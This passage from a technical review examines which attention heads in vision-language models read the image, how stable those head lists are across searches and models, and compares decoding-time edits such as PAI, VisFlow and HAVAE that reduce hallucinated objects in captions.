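The twelve sets of heads that Kadir and Sonntag tested for necessity all come from Qwen3-VL-8B and differ only in the images, the question and the attention source. To measure sampling noise, they split the 400 image strips behind each set into random halves and ranked the heads on each half. They then compared sets that differ in one of these choices, again using 200 strips for each set.

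| What changes | Heads in common among the top 100, median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (two halves of the same data) | – | 96–99 |
| images (comics or COCO photographs) | 84 | 78–91 |
| question (position or named object) | 55 | 35–79 |
| attention source | 49 | 36–79 |

Two random lists of 100 from this model's 1,152 heads would share about nine, so every observed overlap is far above chance. Switching from comics to photographs replaces only about 16 of the 100 heads, although the images look very different. Changing the question or the attention source replaces about half.

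When Kadir and Sonntag read attention from the last prompt token, the two questions had only 35 to 37 heads in common. When they read it from the question's words, the overlap was 73 to 79. The median of 55 for the question is therefore misleading, because no pair had an overlap near it. The overlaps between attention sources also fell into two groups. Lists from the question's words and from the generated answer shared 70 to 79 heads, but each shared only 36 to 51 with a list from the last token.

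Most of the instability therefore comes from the last prompt token. The model is about to begin its reply there, and a description of a comic panel begins differently from a reply to "Find the truck," which may be why the two prompts involve different heads at that position.

The same choices explain much of the difference between two published kinds of head, gaze heads and visual retrieval heads. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the two top 20s share only 2 heads when the retrieval heads are found by reading attention from the question's words. Kadir and Sonntag then kept the question used to find gaze heads but read attention from its words instead of the last token. Of the new top 20, only 7 were among the original gaze heads, while 10 were among the retrieval heads found from the question's words and 14 were among those found from the generated answer, the version Park and colleagues preferred. The two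 names therefore partly reflect where the researchers read the attention, rather than two separate groups of heads in the model.

Short lists of top heads are less stable than long ones. With the object question and the question's words, comics and photographs gave the same top head, but only about a third of the top three to eight heads were the same. The overlap leveled off at 80% to 85% from about 40 heads. Instability at the top of the list could matter for the method of Kang and colleagues, which can locate an object with three heads. But they ranked heads differently, by how often each head's attention was among the most concentrated, so their top three may be more stable.

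Kadir and Sonntag tested whether the heads that turn up in every search are the ones the model needs. They took six pairs of sets and hid the image separately from the heads that both sets contained and from those that only one contained. The common heads were necessary in all three pairs based on the question's words, scoring 0.029 to 0.036 above their random controls. None of the leftover groups had a detectable effect. But in those three pairs the leftover groups contained only 9 to 29 heads, and random subsets of the common heads had no detectable effect at that size either. The experiment therefore can't show whether the common heads matter more individually than the leftover ones.

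### New questions and answer formats

Qian and colleagues ranked all the heads of two models by their text-to-text score, which estimates how much a head favors correct answers over incorrect ones. They then computed rank correlations between the ranking on the adversarial version of POPE and the rankings on other datasets. These included yes/no questions about images from the GQA dataset and a multiple-choice version of POPE, with questions such as which of four objects appears in the image.

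| Compared with adversarial POPE | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen-VL-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| POPE, random version | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| yes/no questions on GQA images | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| multiple-choice questions on COCO images | 0.12 | 0.05 |

For Qwen-VL-Chat, the correlation with a ranking from captions was −0.01. The agreement between the two versions of POPE is unsurprising because they use the same images. The agreement with GQA is better evidence that the ranking holds for new images.

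The large drop for multiple choice probably has little to do with how the model reads the image. The score measures whether a head favors "yes" over "no" for POPE, and whether it favors one letter over the others for multiple choice. There is no reason to expect a head that helps produce "yes" to also help produce "B", even if the model recognizes the object in the same way both times. The score also works best for heads close to the output, where the model determines the form of its answer. Qian and colleagues associate these heads with following the answer format.

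In both Qwen-VL-Chat and LLaVA-1.5, when the heads that read the image were ranked using object words in the prompt, the ranking was largely uncorrelated with the one obtained using object words in the answer. The top ten heads in each ranking still attended to the image more than the average head did.

Knockouts confirm that the two routes matter for different tasks. When Qian and colleagues blocked attention from the prompt's words to the image, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the random version of POPE fell from 85.1% to 52.9%, which is close to guessing. Blocking attention from the output words to the image instead lowered accuracy by only about two points. The pattern on POPE was the same for Qwen-VL-Chat. In Qwen-VL-Chat's captions, blocking the output words' attention to the image raised CHAIR_I from 13.5 to 48.0.

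These uncorrelated rankings may be compatible with the 70 to 79 heads that the question's words and the answer had in common in Qwen3-VL-8B, because a rank correlation covers every head, while the overlap covers only the top of the list. If two rankings of 1,152 heads have 75 of their top 100 in common and are otherwise random, their rank correlation is only about 0.17. Likewise, a correlation of 0.83 over all heads doesn't guarantee the same top 20. Both results may also be right because the two studies used different models and scores.

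Kadir and Sonntag tested whether heads keep their role on new tasks, which is a separate question from whether a new search would rank the same heads first. They hid the image from the four sets of heads they had found from the question's words, this time on eight other benchmarks, including counting, spatial relations and mathematical figures. The search had used none of these images or prompts. The four sets had necessity scores of 0.143 to 0.225, compared with 0.011 to 0.023 for random sets, one for each found set.

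Some of these benchmarks are poor tests of whether a model uses the image. On the mathematical figures, the model gave the correct letter an average probability of 0.73 even with an unrelated picture, because the answers were often easy to guess. A counting benchmark accounted for much of the overall difference. Still, heads found with the prompt "Find the truck" and a row of pictures clearly mattered for other questions about other images. Park and colleagues similarly found that masking heads chosen for drawing boxes also lowered accuracy on colors and counting.

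The evidence is weaker that the heads Qian and colleagues selected with POPE also work on other tasks. They reused these heads in their intervention on MME, whose questions also cover counts, positions and colors, and the total score rose from 540 to 600, averaged over three runs. But the unmodified model's score had a standard deviation of 40 between runs, and both tests use yes/no questions.

SPIN, which suppresses heads while the model writes, rests on the claim that the relevant heads change with each query. The stable lists don't contradict this, because a ranking averaged over hundreds of examples can stay nearly the same even if the most active heads vary a lot between questions. Kang and colleagues located far more objects when they used the same three heads for every picture than when they chose new heads for each. This favors a fixed list for locating named objects, but it doesn't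 show that the relevant heads stay the same, because a choice based on one picture is also noisier. Testing whether the relevant heads change would require measuring each head's effect on the same question several times, for example with small changes to the image, and comparing that variation with the variation between questions.

### Why head numbers don't carry over

Within a layer, the number of a head has no meaning. The layer adds up the contributions of its heads:

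$$\text{output}=\sum_{h=1}^{32}\text{head}_h\,W_O^{(h)},$$

where $W_O^{(h)}$ is the part of the layer's output matrix that belongs to head $h$. If head 3 and head 17 trade places, along with their matrices, the sum stays the same and so does everything the model writes. Which number ends up with which role depends on the random values at the start of training.

Head 3 in layer 14 of one model has no special connection to head 3 in layer 14 of a separately trained model. Across such models, researchers can compare only how deep the image-reading heads are, what share of all heads they make up, and whether they have the same function. Depth is best expressed as a fraction of the total number of layers, which differs between models.

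Models derived from the same weights are an exception. LLaVA-1.5 started from the weights of Vicuna-7B, so its heads kept their positions when it was trained to use images.

### Inheritance from the text model

Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, tested whether heads also keep their function. They gave a model a context (a text or an image), a question, and an answer that was either true to the context or not. For each head, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two kinds of answer from the head's output at the answer's last token. The classifier's accuracy on held-out examples is the head's Truth Score.

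The attention-head scores of Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B correlated with those of the vision-language models built from them at 0.77 to 0.98 when the researchers used the same dataset for both. But in two of the three setups, the vision-language model got the same text as its text model, with either no image or a black one, so high correlations there mainly show that it still handles text as before. When the datasets differed and the vision-language models got real images, the correlation in the Vicuna family was 0.51 to 0.64.

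Vicuna's head scores had a correlation of only 0.04 to 0.08 with those of Mistral-7B, an unrelated text model. This helps rule out the possibility that heads in early layers simply score low in every model, which would make Mistral's scores correlate with Vicuna's too. But the near-zero correlation doesn't show that Mistral lacks such heads, because heads are numbered arbitrarily and similar heads could have different numbers in the two models.

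Training on images also left most heads nearly unchanged, which is a plausible reason for the inheritance. The average difference between the head weights of Vicuna and its LLaVA descendants was about 0.03, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral, though the larger number again compares heads that have only their position in common.

Choi and colleagues also argue that high-scoring heads survive because they are in the middle and deep layers, which change less than the early ones. Their evidence is thin. In LLaVA-1.5, 16 of the top 20 heads are in layers 10 to 31, but those layers contain 69% of all heads, so about 14 would be expected there by chance.

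A high Truth Score shows that a head's output contains information about whether an answer is true, but not that the head reads the image or that the model uses the information. In a few example pictures, the three heads with the highest Vicuna scores attended to the relevant person or object in LLaVA-1.5. The attention maps of the three lowest-scoring heads showed stripes that hardly changed with the question. Surprisingly, scores from text alone picked out heads with sensible image attention, but a few pictures can't establish how often this happens.

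In a more practical test, Choi and colleagues applied a text model's Truth Scores to its descendants, amplifying heads in proportion to their scores while the models wrote captions. In LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_S fell from 23.0 to 17.4 with Vicuna's scores and to 21.6 with LLaVA's own. In Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct, it fell from 13.2 to 12.2 with the text model's scores and to 7.8 with its own. The inherited scores helped in both models, but clearly less in Qwen. Choi and colleagues compared their method with random amplification only on POPE, so the caption results don't show how much the choice of heads mattered.

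The scores also helped after specialized fine-tuning. With scores from Mistral-7B-Instruct, the accuracy of LLaVA-Med, a medical model descended from it, rose from 48.8% to 55.0% on 500 questions about lung scans.

Rudman and colleagues also found that two vision-language models built on Qwen2 shared five of their top ten prompt-copying heads. They measured the effect of removing the heads, while Choi and colleagues measured what a classifier could extract from them. Neither study searched for localization heads in a text model, which has no image to attend to.

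### Counterparts in unrelated models

Choi and colleagues also looked for structure shared by Vicuna and Mistral. Each head's classifier is a list of weights, one for each number in the head's output. They found the single rotation that brought Vicuna's classifiers as close as possible to Mistral's, then used the rotated classifiers to score Mistral's heads. The correlation with Mistral's own scores rose from 0.10 to 0.31.

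They conclude that the two families partly agree on which heads are truthful but represent the information differently. But the rise could simply come from the fitting, since the rotation already uses Mistral's classifiers and some agreement with Mistral's scores is expected. The rotation also pairs heads by number, which is arbitrary. Repeating the calculation with Vicuna's heads in random order would show how much of the 0.31 comes from fitting alone.

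Heads in different models are better compared by function than by layer. The few heads that Schaumlöffel and colleagues found to matter for naming and locating objects are in the early to middle layers of LLaVA-1.5 and the middle to late layers of InternVL-3.5. Yet the two models seem to locate objects in a similar way. The tokens that cover the object determine the edges of the bounding box, and the arrangement of the tokens inside it hardly matters.

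The difference in depth has no clear cause. The two families differ in their image encoder, language model and training, and any of these could be responsible. An intervention designed for the middle layers of LLaVA could miss many of the corresponding heads if applied to the same layers of InternVL.

Model size also matters. When Kadir and Sonntag repeated their pointing tasks on other models, they searched for heads separately in each one and steered the top 20. The table gives the steering scores for two model families.

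| Model | Position question, last token (gaze heads) | Object question, question's words | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.161 | 0.033 | −0.041 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.127 | 0.189 | −0.010 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.122 | 0.168 | −0.020 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.003 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.102 | 0.150 | −0.054 |

Gaze heads steered the answer in Qwen models of every size, but the other search found better heads in the two larger models and much worse ones in the smallest. In the smaller InternVL model, neither search found heads that could steer the answer much. Kadir and Sonntag compressed the weights of the 32B and 14B models, so size was not the only difference. They also used the strong steering that gives variable results, with one random set per model.

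A search that succeeds in one model may work only partly in a related model. The heads found from an object question's words were also necessary in Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, but those found from a position question's words were not. Their necessity scores were −0.005 and 0.001, no better than those of random heads.

Overlap between different searches is harder to compare across models, because each overlap has to be judged against the number expected by chance. In seven other models, gaze heads and the heads found from the words of an object question shared between 25 and 86 of their top 100. But in some of these models, a random list of 100 also shared more than 70 heads with the discovered ones. This would happen in a model with only about 130 heads to rank, where any two lists of 100 must overlap heavily.

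### Using a fixed list

A fixed list of heads can work well in the model it came from, for the kind of prompt and answer used to find it. Researchers can use localization heads to draw boxes on thousands of new images without repeating the search. Heads that carry image information into the question may also be worth reusing on other question-answering tasks, if tests show that the new task depends on them.

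The list of heads found in a base model is a reasonable starting point for a model fine-tuned from it. Ablating those heads in the fine-tuned model would show whether they still have the same effect. For an unrelated model, only the search procedure can be reused, and even that may fail.

No list of heads that read the image is complete, since measuring attention from a different source would replace up to two-thirds of it. Success on one format also doesn't justify using the same heads on another. Someone who wants fewer false objects in captions should search for heads using captions, because performance on POPE depends mainly on what the question's words read from the image.

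A new search is often quick. Choi and colleagues needed 30 to 40 minutes on one GPU to score every head of a vision-language model with about 10,000 examples, compared with 10 to 20 minutes for a text model. Ablating heads one at a time takes longer, but a small sample may be enough to check an existing list. A list found with still images and English prompts should be checked this way before anyone uses it on video or in another language.

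## Raising attention to the image

Raising a model's attention to the image during generation has lowered CHAIR scores in many tests, although one team found that it had no effect. The rationale is that models may name false objects because they attend too much to their own text and too little to the image. Comparisons of true and false object words give this explanation only mixed support.

### What the edit does to the weights

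Raising a head's attention to the image lowers its attention to everything else. Suppose that the image tokens hold a share $s$ of the attention, and an edit multiplies their exponentiated scores, the terms that the softmax adds up, by $m$. The new share is

$$s'=\frac{m\,s}{m\,s+1-s}.$$

Doubling the image tokens' exponential terms in the softmax raises their combined share of attention from 0.20 to 0.33. The weight of every other token falls by one-sixth, whether it is a misleading word or one the sentence needs. Adding 0.69 to each image score before the softmax has the same effect.

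In the example of the woman on the phone, doubling the image terms lowers the head's push toward "bench" from 0.745 to 0.53. The image patches still provide little evidence of a bench, but the word "sitting" now has less weight. Removing all attention to text would lower the push to 0.11. Raising attention to the image can therefore work simply by reducing the text's influence.

### PAI

Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Image*, introduced PAI (Pay Attention to Image), the method that most later ones build on. They first tested three models by cutting each caption just before a false object, removing the image and letting the model continue. In a substantial share of cases, the model named the same object within the next ten tokens, which they call text inertia. They tested only false objects, however, and the preceding text might predict many objects that were in the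 image just as well.

PAI makes two changes. First, at the position that predicts the next word, it raises the score $s_j$ of every image token before the softmax:

$$s_j\;\leftarrow\;s_j+\alpha\,|s_j|.$$

It does this in all heads except those in the earliest layers. The edit starts at the layer where the first input token becomes an attention sink, which Liu and colleagues determine from the similarity of the hidden states. The strength $\alpha$ is 0.5 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.6 for Shikra and 0.2 for MiniGPT-4.

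Second, PAI runs the model again without the image and subtracts a little of that prediction:

$$\text{new score}=\gamma\cdot\text{score with image}-(\gamma-1)\cdot\text{score without image},\qquad \gamma=1.1.$$

If "phone" and "bench" both score 5 with the image, but "phone" scores 2 without it and "bench" scores 6, the subtraction gives them new scores of 5.3 and 4.9, which favors "phone", the word that depends on the image.

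The first change does not raise all patches equally. The table applies it with $\alpha=0.5$ to four invented scores.

| Patch | Score before | Score after | Softmax term multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| attention sink | 6 | 9 | 20 |
| phone | 4 | 6 | 7.4 |
| wall | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| sky | −4 | −2 | 7.4 |

The sink's weight starts at 7.4 times the phone's and ends at 20 times. The sky's weight, which was almost zero, grows by the same factor as the phone's. *PAINT* (2025) criticizes PAI for boosting all image tokens equally and so amplifying noise. The boost is not quite equal, but the example supports the concern about noise.

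With greedy decoding, PAI lowered CHAIR_S from 46.6 to 24.8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 51.2 to 37.6 in Shikra, and from 32.8 to 26.3 in MiniGPT-4. The results depend heavily on the strength, as these scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B show. Every row except the first also includes the subtraction.

| $\alpha$ | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| unmodified | 46.2 | 13.8 | 75.9 |
| 0.2 | 47.4 | 13.6 | 76.9 |
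| 0.4 | 42.4 | 12.4 | 76.9 |
| 0.5 | 24.6 | 6.8 | 74.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 62.6 |

Strengths up to 0.2 have almost no effect, and at 0.6 the captions name far fewer true objects. The results at low strengths also show that the subtraction does little by itself in LLaVA-1.5. It has more effect in MiniGPT-4, where raising $\gamma$ from 1.1 to 2.0 lowered CHAIR_S from 21.2 to 8.4 but also lowered F1 from 70.3 to 64.3.

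Liu and colleagues also tried adding 1.0 to the score of every image token, which multiplies each image token's softmax term by 2.7 and would raise the image's share of attention from 0.20 to 0.40. CHAIR_S rose from 46.2 to 52.8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 44.0 to 46.6 in LLaVA-1.5-13B. Increasing the image's total share is therefore not enough to reduce false objects.

### Four tests of the same method

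Other teams have since used PAI as a baseline, including Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*. The table gives CHAIR_S without and with PAI, using greedy decoding.

| Test by | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Shikra | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 46.6 → 24.8 | 51.2 → 37.6 | 32.8 → 26.3 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 53.0 → 24.2 | 57.6 → 38.6 | 31.8 → 23.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | 48.2 → 23.8 | 56.8 → 36.1 | 28.2 → 22.6 |
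| Zohrabi and colleagues | 51.6 → 34.5 | 53.0 → 49.9 | 30.6 → 29.3 |

The first three tests agree closely. Zohrabi and colleagues used the official code but found a smaller gain in LLaVA-1.5 and very little gain in the other two models. With beam search, which keeps several candidate captions and picks the most probable, Shikra's CHAIR_S got worse, rising from 44.2 to 48.0.

A small difference in settings could explain much of this. The 34.5 for LLaVA-1.5 is between the original results for strengths of 0.4 and 0.5. In Shikra, the original tests gave 51.6 at a strength of 0.5 and 37.2 at 0.6. The choice of layers also matters in Shikra, where editing every layer left CHAIR_S at 56.4, the same as without PAI. Whatever the reason, someone who applies PAI to a new model has to tune it and can't count on halving the false objects.

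### Raising attention only in the middle layers

Jiang and colleagues restricted the edit to layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5, where they think image content moves to the object word. They also replaced each head's own score with an average over all $H$ heads in the layer:

$$s_j^{(h)}\;\leftarrow\;s_j^{(h)}+\alpha\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'=1}^{H}\bigl|s_j^{(h')}\bigr|.$$

Suppose a layer's two heads give a patch scores of 4 and 0. With $\alpha=0.5$, PAI would add 2 to the first score and nothing to the second, while this formula adds 1 to both. The aim is to raise the patches on which many heads agree, but heads often agree on attention sinks too. The formula also raises a patch that every head scores at −4 as much as one they all score at 4.

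In LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR_S fell from 53.0 to 25.0 and CHAIR_I from 15.6 to 6.7, with hardly any change in F1. Applying the edit to layers 3 to 13 of Shikra lowered CHAIR_S from 57.6 to 23.8. Jiang and colleagues then moved the edit to other layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Layers edited | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 53.0 | 15.6 | 76.7 |
| 0–4 | 31.0 | 10.4 | 77.1 |
| 5–18 | 25.0 | 6.7 | 76.1 |
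| 19–26 | 53.4 | 14.3 | 77.5 |
| 27–31 | 53.4 | 15.7 | 77.2 |

The edit works in the first 19 layers and has almost no effect after that. It works surprisingly well in the early layers, given that there are only five of them. The model may already have copied what it will use from the image before the late layers run, which would explain why more attention to the image in those layers adds little.

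Most of the gain comes late in the caption. When captions were limited to 64 tokens, the edit lowered CHAIR_S only from 23.8 to 18.2. This is consistent with the edit offsetting the decline in image attention as the text grows, but also with it simply stopping the model from adding doubtful objects at the end.

Jiang and colleagues also tried PAI's formula in the same layers, without the subtraction. This gave a CHAIR_S of 26.6 in LLaVA-1.5, so neither the averaging nor the second run without the image is essential in that model. In Shikra, it gave 45.8, compared with 23.8 for their own formula, so the averaging may matter there.

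### Amplifying the heads that respond to the image

A head can matter for reading the image without giving it much attention, for instance if it reads words that already carry image content. He, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking the Code of Hallucination in LVLMs with Vision-aware Head Divergence*, therefore chose heads by their output. For each head $i$ in layer $\ell$, they compared the output vector $A_{\ell,i}$ with and without the image:

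$$\text{VHD}_{\ell,i}=\bigl\|A_{\ell,i}(\text{image, text})-A_{\ell,i}(\text{text})\bigr\|.$$

Some heads score high only because their output grows sharply when the image is removed. He et al. set the scores of these outliers to zero, then select the top-scoring half of the heads in each edited layer and double their outputs. In LLaVA-1.5, they edit the second layer and the last 14. For each image, they choose the heads when the model predicts the first word of the caption and keep the same heads for the rest of it.

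The method amplifies the outputs of selected heads without changing their attention weights, so doubling a head's output also doubles what the head copies from text. In the bench example, a selected head's push toward "bench" would rise from 0.745 to 1.49. The method can help only if the selected heads mostly support true objects.

Raising attention to the image seems to reduce hallucination on average. Over five samples of 500 images, CHAIR_S fell from 49.7 to 33.3 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 45.3 to 37.8 in InstructBLIP and from 29.1 to 25.0 in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Scores varied by about 1 to 3 points between samples, so the drop in LLaVA-1.5 is far larger than chance would explain. Its captions stayed nearly the same length, at 81 words instead of 83.

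When He and colleagues used the heads chosen for one image on all the others, CHAIR_S was 44.7 in LLaVA-1.5. In LLaVA-NeXT it rose to 37.0, worse than without any edit. They conclude that the heads must be chosen separately for each image. But a list from one image is a weak test of fixed lists, because it reflects that image's peculiarities. A ranking averaged over many images would be a fairer comparison. So would a random half of the heads in each layer, since random heads can also change a model's answers.

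### Taking attention away from sinks

Raising attention to the image does little good if a sink absorbs the increase. Kang and colleagues, who also identified the localization heads, proposed a different edit in *See What You Are Told* (2025). As Tang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important*, describe it, the method takes spare attention from the first token of the input and from sinks in the image and gives it to other image tokens. In its simplest form, such an edit moves a fraction $p$ of the sinks' weight and divides it in proportion to the existing weights:

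$$a_j\;\leftarrow\;a_j+p\,\Bigl(\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{sinks}}a_k\Bigr)\frac{a_j}{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{other image tokens}}a_i}.$$

Suppose the sinks hold 0.40 of the attention weight, other image tokens 0.10 and text 0.50. Moving half of the sinks' weight to the other image tokens triples their weight to 0.30 and leaves the text at 0.50. PAI, in contrast, also takes weight from the text.

In tests by Tang and colleagues, redistribution raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 from 81.5 to 82.0 on the random version of POPE, from 76.5 to 77.4 on the popular version, and by less than 0.1 on the adversarial version. These gains are smaller than the error in POPE's labels, and captions would be a better test.

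#### VisFlow

VisFlow, the method of Tang and colleagues, looks for important patches in the attention that image tokens pay to one another. Each patch gets a score equal to the attention it receives from all other patches, averaged over heads. In each layer, patches above half of the highest score count as sinks, and others above a twentieth of it as salient. VisFlow multiplies the weights on these patches and then rescales all weights to sum to 1:

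$$a_j\;\leftarrow\;\begin{cases}k\,a_j & \text{if patch } j \text{ is salient}\\ \delta\,a_j & \text{if patch } j \text{ is a sink.}\end{cases}$$

For captions, $k$ is 10 and $\delta$ is 0.4. If there are no sinks and the salient patches start with 0.10 of a head's attention, the method raises their share to 0.53. In LLaVA-1.5, the image tokens come before the question and can't attend to it, so the method picks the same patches whichever object the model is about to name. It can therefore shift attention from the background to the foreground, but not from one foreground object to another, such as from a dog to a ball.

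For POPE, Tang and colleagues multiply both kinds of patch by 20. They suspect that sinks summarize the whole scene, which would help the model answer whether an object is present. If so, the same tokens would distract the model in one task and help it in the other.

VisFlow also suppresses attention to text and to the system prompt in selected heads. With captions limited to 64 tokens, it lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S from 20 to 15 and its CHAIR_I from 6.8 to 3.8, and raised recall from 59.1% to 63.1%. On POPE, it raised F1 by 8 to 11 points, but from an unusually low baseline. Tang and colleagues report an F1 of 87.1 on the popular version, only one point above the score that LLaVA-1.5's developers published for the unmodified model.

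#### Vocabulary hijacking

Chen and colleagues identify sinks by converting the vector of each image token directly into word probabilities after each layer. For a patch that shows a phone, the most probable word is nonsense at first and becomes "phone" after layer 20. Some background patches, which they call inert tokens, draw a lot of attention but produce the same meaningless word, such as "kwiet", in nearly every layer.

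They then score each head by its attention to all other image tokens, averaged over words for objects that are present:

$$\text{NHAR}_h=\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{image, not inert}}a_h(j).$$

HAVAE raises attention to the image in the 450 highest-scoring heads, 44% of those in LLaVA-1.5-7B, using the head-averaged formula of Jiang and colleagues. It does so for every image token, including the inert ones. The formula contains absolute values, which matter only for scores before the softmax, but Chen and colleagues write it for the weights after the softmax, which are all positive.

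| Model | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.2 → 18.2 | 14.2 → 3.8 | 76.4 → 76.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 41.6 → 21.8 | 11.1 → 5.0 | 79.3 → 79.8 |
| Shikra | 56.8 → 15.8 | 14.8 → 5.0 | 75.4 → 71.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.2 → 21.8 | 8.8 → 6.9 | 73.7 → 72.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 27.6 → 22.8 | 8.8 → 6.2 | 79.2 → 79.4 |

HAVAE uses one fixed list of heads per model, so it does not have to choose heads for each image. A list based on ten images worked about as well as one based on 500 (CHAIR_S of 18.8 and 18.2). That suggests either that the ranking of heads is stable or that the exact choice matters little when the list includes nearly half of the model's heads.

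To test their method of selecting heads, Chen and colleagues instead chose the heads with the most total image attention. CHAIR_S dropped to 7.8, but F1 also fell, to 65.8, because the captions left out many objects that were in the image. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence for excluding inert tokens. But the result looks much like that of PAI at too high a strength, and raising attention less in the same heads might have worked as well as HAVAE.

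Also lowering attention to the inert tokens didn't help. CHAIR_S was 18.2 without this penalty and between 19.0 and 20.2 with it. So these sinks may help identify useful heads even if lowering attention to the sinks doesn't improve captions.

The gains are smaller in newer models. HAVAE reduced the number of captions with false objects by 62% in LLaVA-1.5-7B but only 17% in Qwen2-VL. The method of He and colleagues reduced it by 33% in LLaVA-1.5 and 14% in LLaVA-NeXT. Choi and colleagues got a larger reduction in Qwen2.5-VL by amplifying heads according to their Truth Scores, so such edits can still help a newer model.

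### Raising image attention or cutting text attention

Yang and colleagues found that increasing attention to image tokens had no effect on hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Decreasing attention to text reduced hallucination, but only when they did so in the hallucination heads. This seems to contradict the results of all the methods above, which differ from one another in what they change.

| Method | Layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Heads | Other changes |
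|---|---|---|---|
| PAI | all but the earliest | all | subtracts the prediction without the image |
| Middle-layer edit | 5–18 | all | none |
| Doubled head outputs | the second and the last 14 | half in each layer | also doubles what the heads read from text |
| VisFlow | from layer 2 | all | cuts attention to text and system prompt |
| HAVAE | any | 450 of 1,024 | none |
| Cutting text attention | mostly middle and late | 20 hallucination heads | none |

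The choice of heads may explain much of the disagreement. Hallucination heads attend far more to text than to the image, and they may copy little information from the image about which objects it contains. If Yang and colleagues raised image attention in these heads, the change may have added little information about the objects. PAI and the middle-layer edit also affect the heads that read objects from the image.

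The depth of the hallucination heads supports the same conclusion, since many are in layers where Jiang and colleagues also found that raising image attention had no effect on CHAIR_S. If Yang and colleagues multiplied all image weights by the same factor, their edit resembled the uniform raise that failed in Liu and colleagues' tests.

The arithmetic of the weights is another reason to expect different results. Suppose a hallucination head gives 0.10 of its attention to the image, 0.475 to text and 0.425 to system tokens, which act mostly as sinks. The table compares tripling the image weights with cutting the text weights to a third, rescaling the weights to sum to 1 in each case.

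| Edit | Image | Text | System tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0.475 | 0.425 |
| image weights tripled | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| text weights cut to a third | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.62 |

Tripling the image weights raises the image's share of attention more than cutting the text weights to a third does, but the text still has a share of 0.40. Cutting the text weights halves the text's share, and most of the freed weight goes to tokens with little content. If the text leads the model to name the false object, cutting the text weights should work much better. Without the rescaling, raising image attention would leave the text's contribution unchanged.

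In an ablation on LLaVA-1.5, Tang and colleagues tested changes to image attention separately from cuts to attention on the text and system prompt.

| Version of VisFlow | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| unmodified model | 20 | 6.8 | 59.1 |
| image edit only | 16 | 5.3 | 58.4 |
| both cuts only | 16 | 4.8 | 56.7 |
| image edit and text cut | 12 | 4.0 | 60.1 |
| image edit and system cut | 18 | 6.4 | 61.1 |
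| all three | 15 | 3.8 | 63.1 |

The image edit and the cuts each lower CHAIR_S by four points. Tang and colleagues left out the image edit in MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2, and the cuts lowered CHAIR_S from 25 to 18 in MiniGPT-4 and from 23 to 16 in mPLUG-Owl2. But every CHAIR_S value is a whole number, as it would be for a sample of 100 captions, and with so few captions a four-point difference could easily be chance.

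False objects may also have more than one cause. *Modality Bias in LVLMs* (2025) describes hallucinating models that focus too much on text and others that focus too much on the image, and proposes a method to balance the two. Wang and colleagues likewise found a group of false objects with unusually high image attention. Raising image attention further would probably not help with those. Raising it can also have side effects on the text. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports that PAI makes captions repeat image content.

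The evidence is strongest for raising image attention across many heads in the first 19 layers of LLaVA-1.5, and for cutting text attention in a few hallucination heads. None of these experiments shows whether raising image attention works because the model uses more information from the image or because it uses less from the text, since most of them change both at once.

Researchers could separate the effect of raising attention to the image from that of cutting attention to text by moving weight to and from the first input token, which carries little content. One run would raise attention to the image and take the weight only from that token, leaving attention to text unchanged. The other would cut attention to text and give the weight to that token, leaving attention to the image unchanged. Both runs should change the same heads by the same amount of weight, with random heads from the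 same layers as a control. If only the second run reduced hallucinated objects, raising image attention would be an indirect way of cutting attention to text. Repeating the test on Qwen3-VL or InternVL3.5 would show whether the result is specific to LLaVA-1.5.

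## Silencing, gating and retraining chosen heads

Hallucination heads attend mostly to text, but the model may need some of that text to write fluent sentences. When Yang and colleagues set these heads' attention to text to zero in LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR_I fell, but so did the captions' BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with human-written ones. One remedy is to edit a head only at the steps where it relies heavily on text.

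### Cutting text attention only when it is high

Yang and colleagues apply this rule to each listed head every time the model predicts a word:

1. Add up the head's attention to the user's instruction and to the caption so far.
2. If the sum is above a threshold, set all of those weights to zero for this step.
3. Otherwise, leave the head alone.

The settings are 20 heads and a threshold of 0.4 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 10 heads and a threshold of 0.5 for MiniGPT-4, where fewer heads stand out.

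The head in the bench example puts 0.50 of its attention on text. If it were on the list, the rule would cut its push toward "bench" from 0.745 to 0.055, leaving only the part that comes from the image. The image weights don't change because the rule acts after the softmax. A head with 0.35 of its attention on text would fall below the threshold and keep its full output, even if all of that attention went to one misleading word. The rule depends only on a head's total attention to text, so it can't distinguish harmful attention from useful attention. Still, for the same number of heads, it gave a better balance of BLEU and CHAIR_I than zeroing the text weights at every step.

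Yang and colleagues tested the rule on 500 images from COCO and 500 from NoCaps, which includes objects outside COCO's categories. The table gives CHAIR_S, including results for a retrained version of each model and for OPERA, a form of beam search that penalizes captions for relying too much on a few summary tokens.

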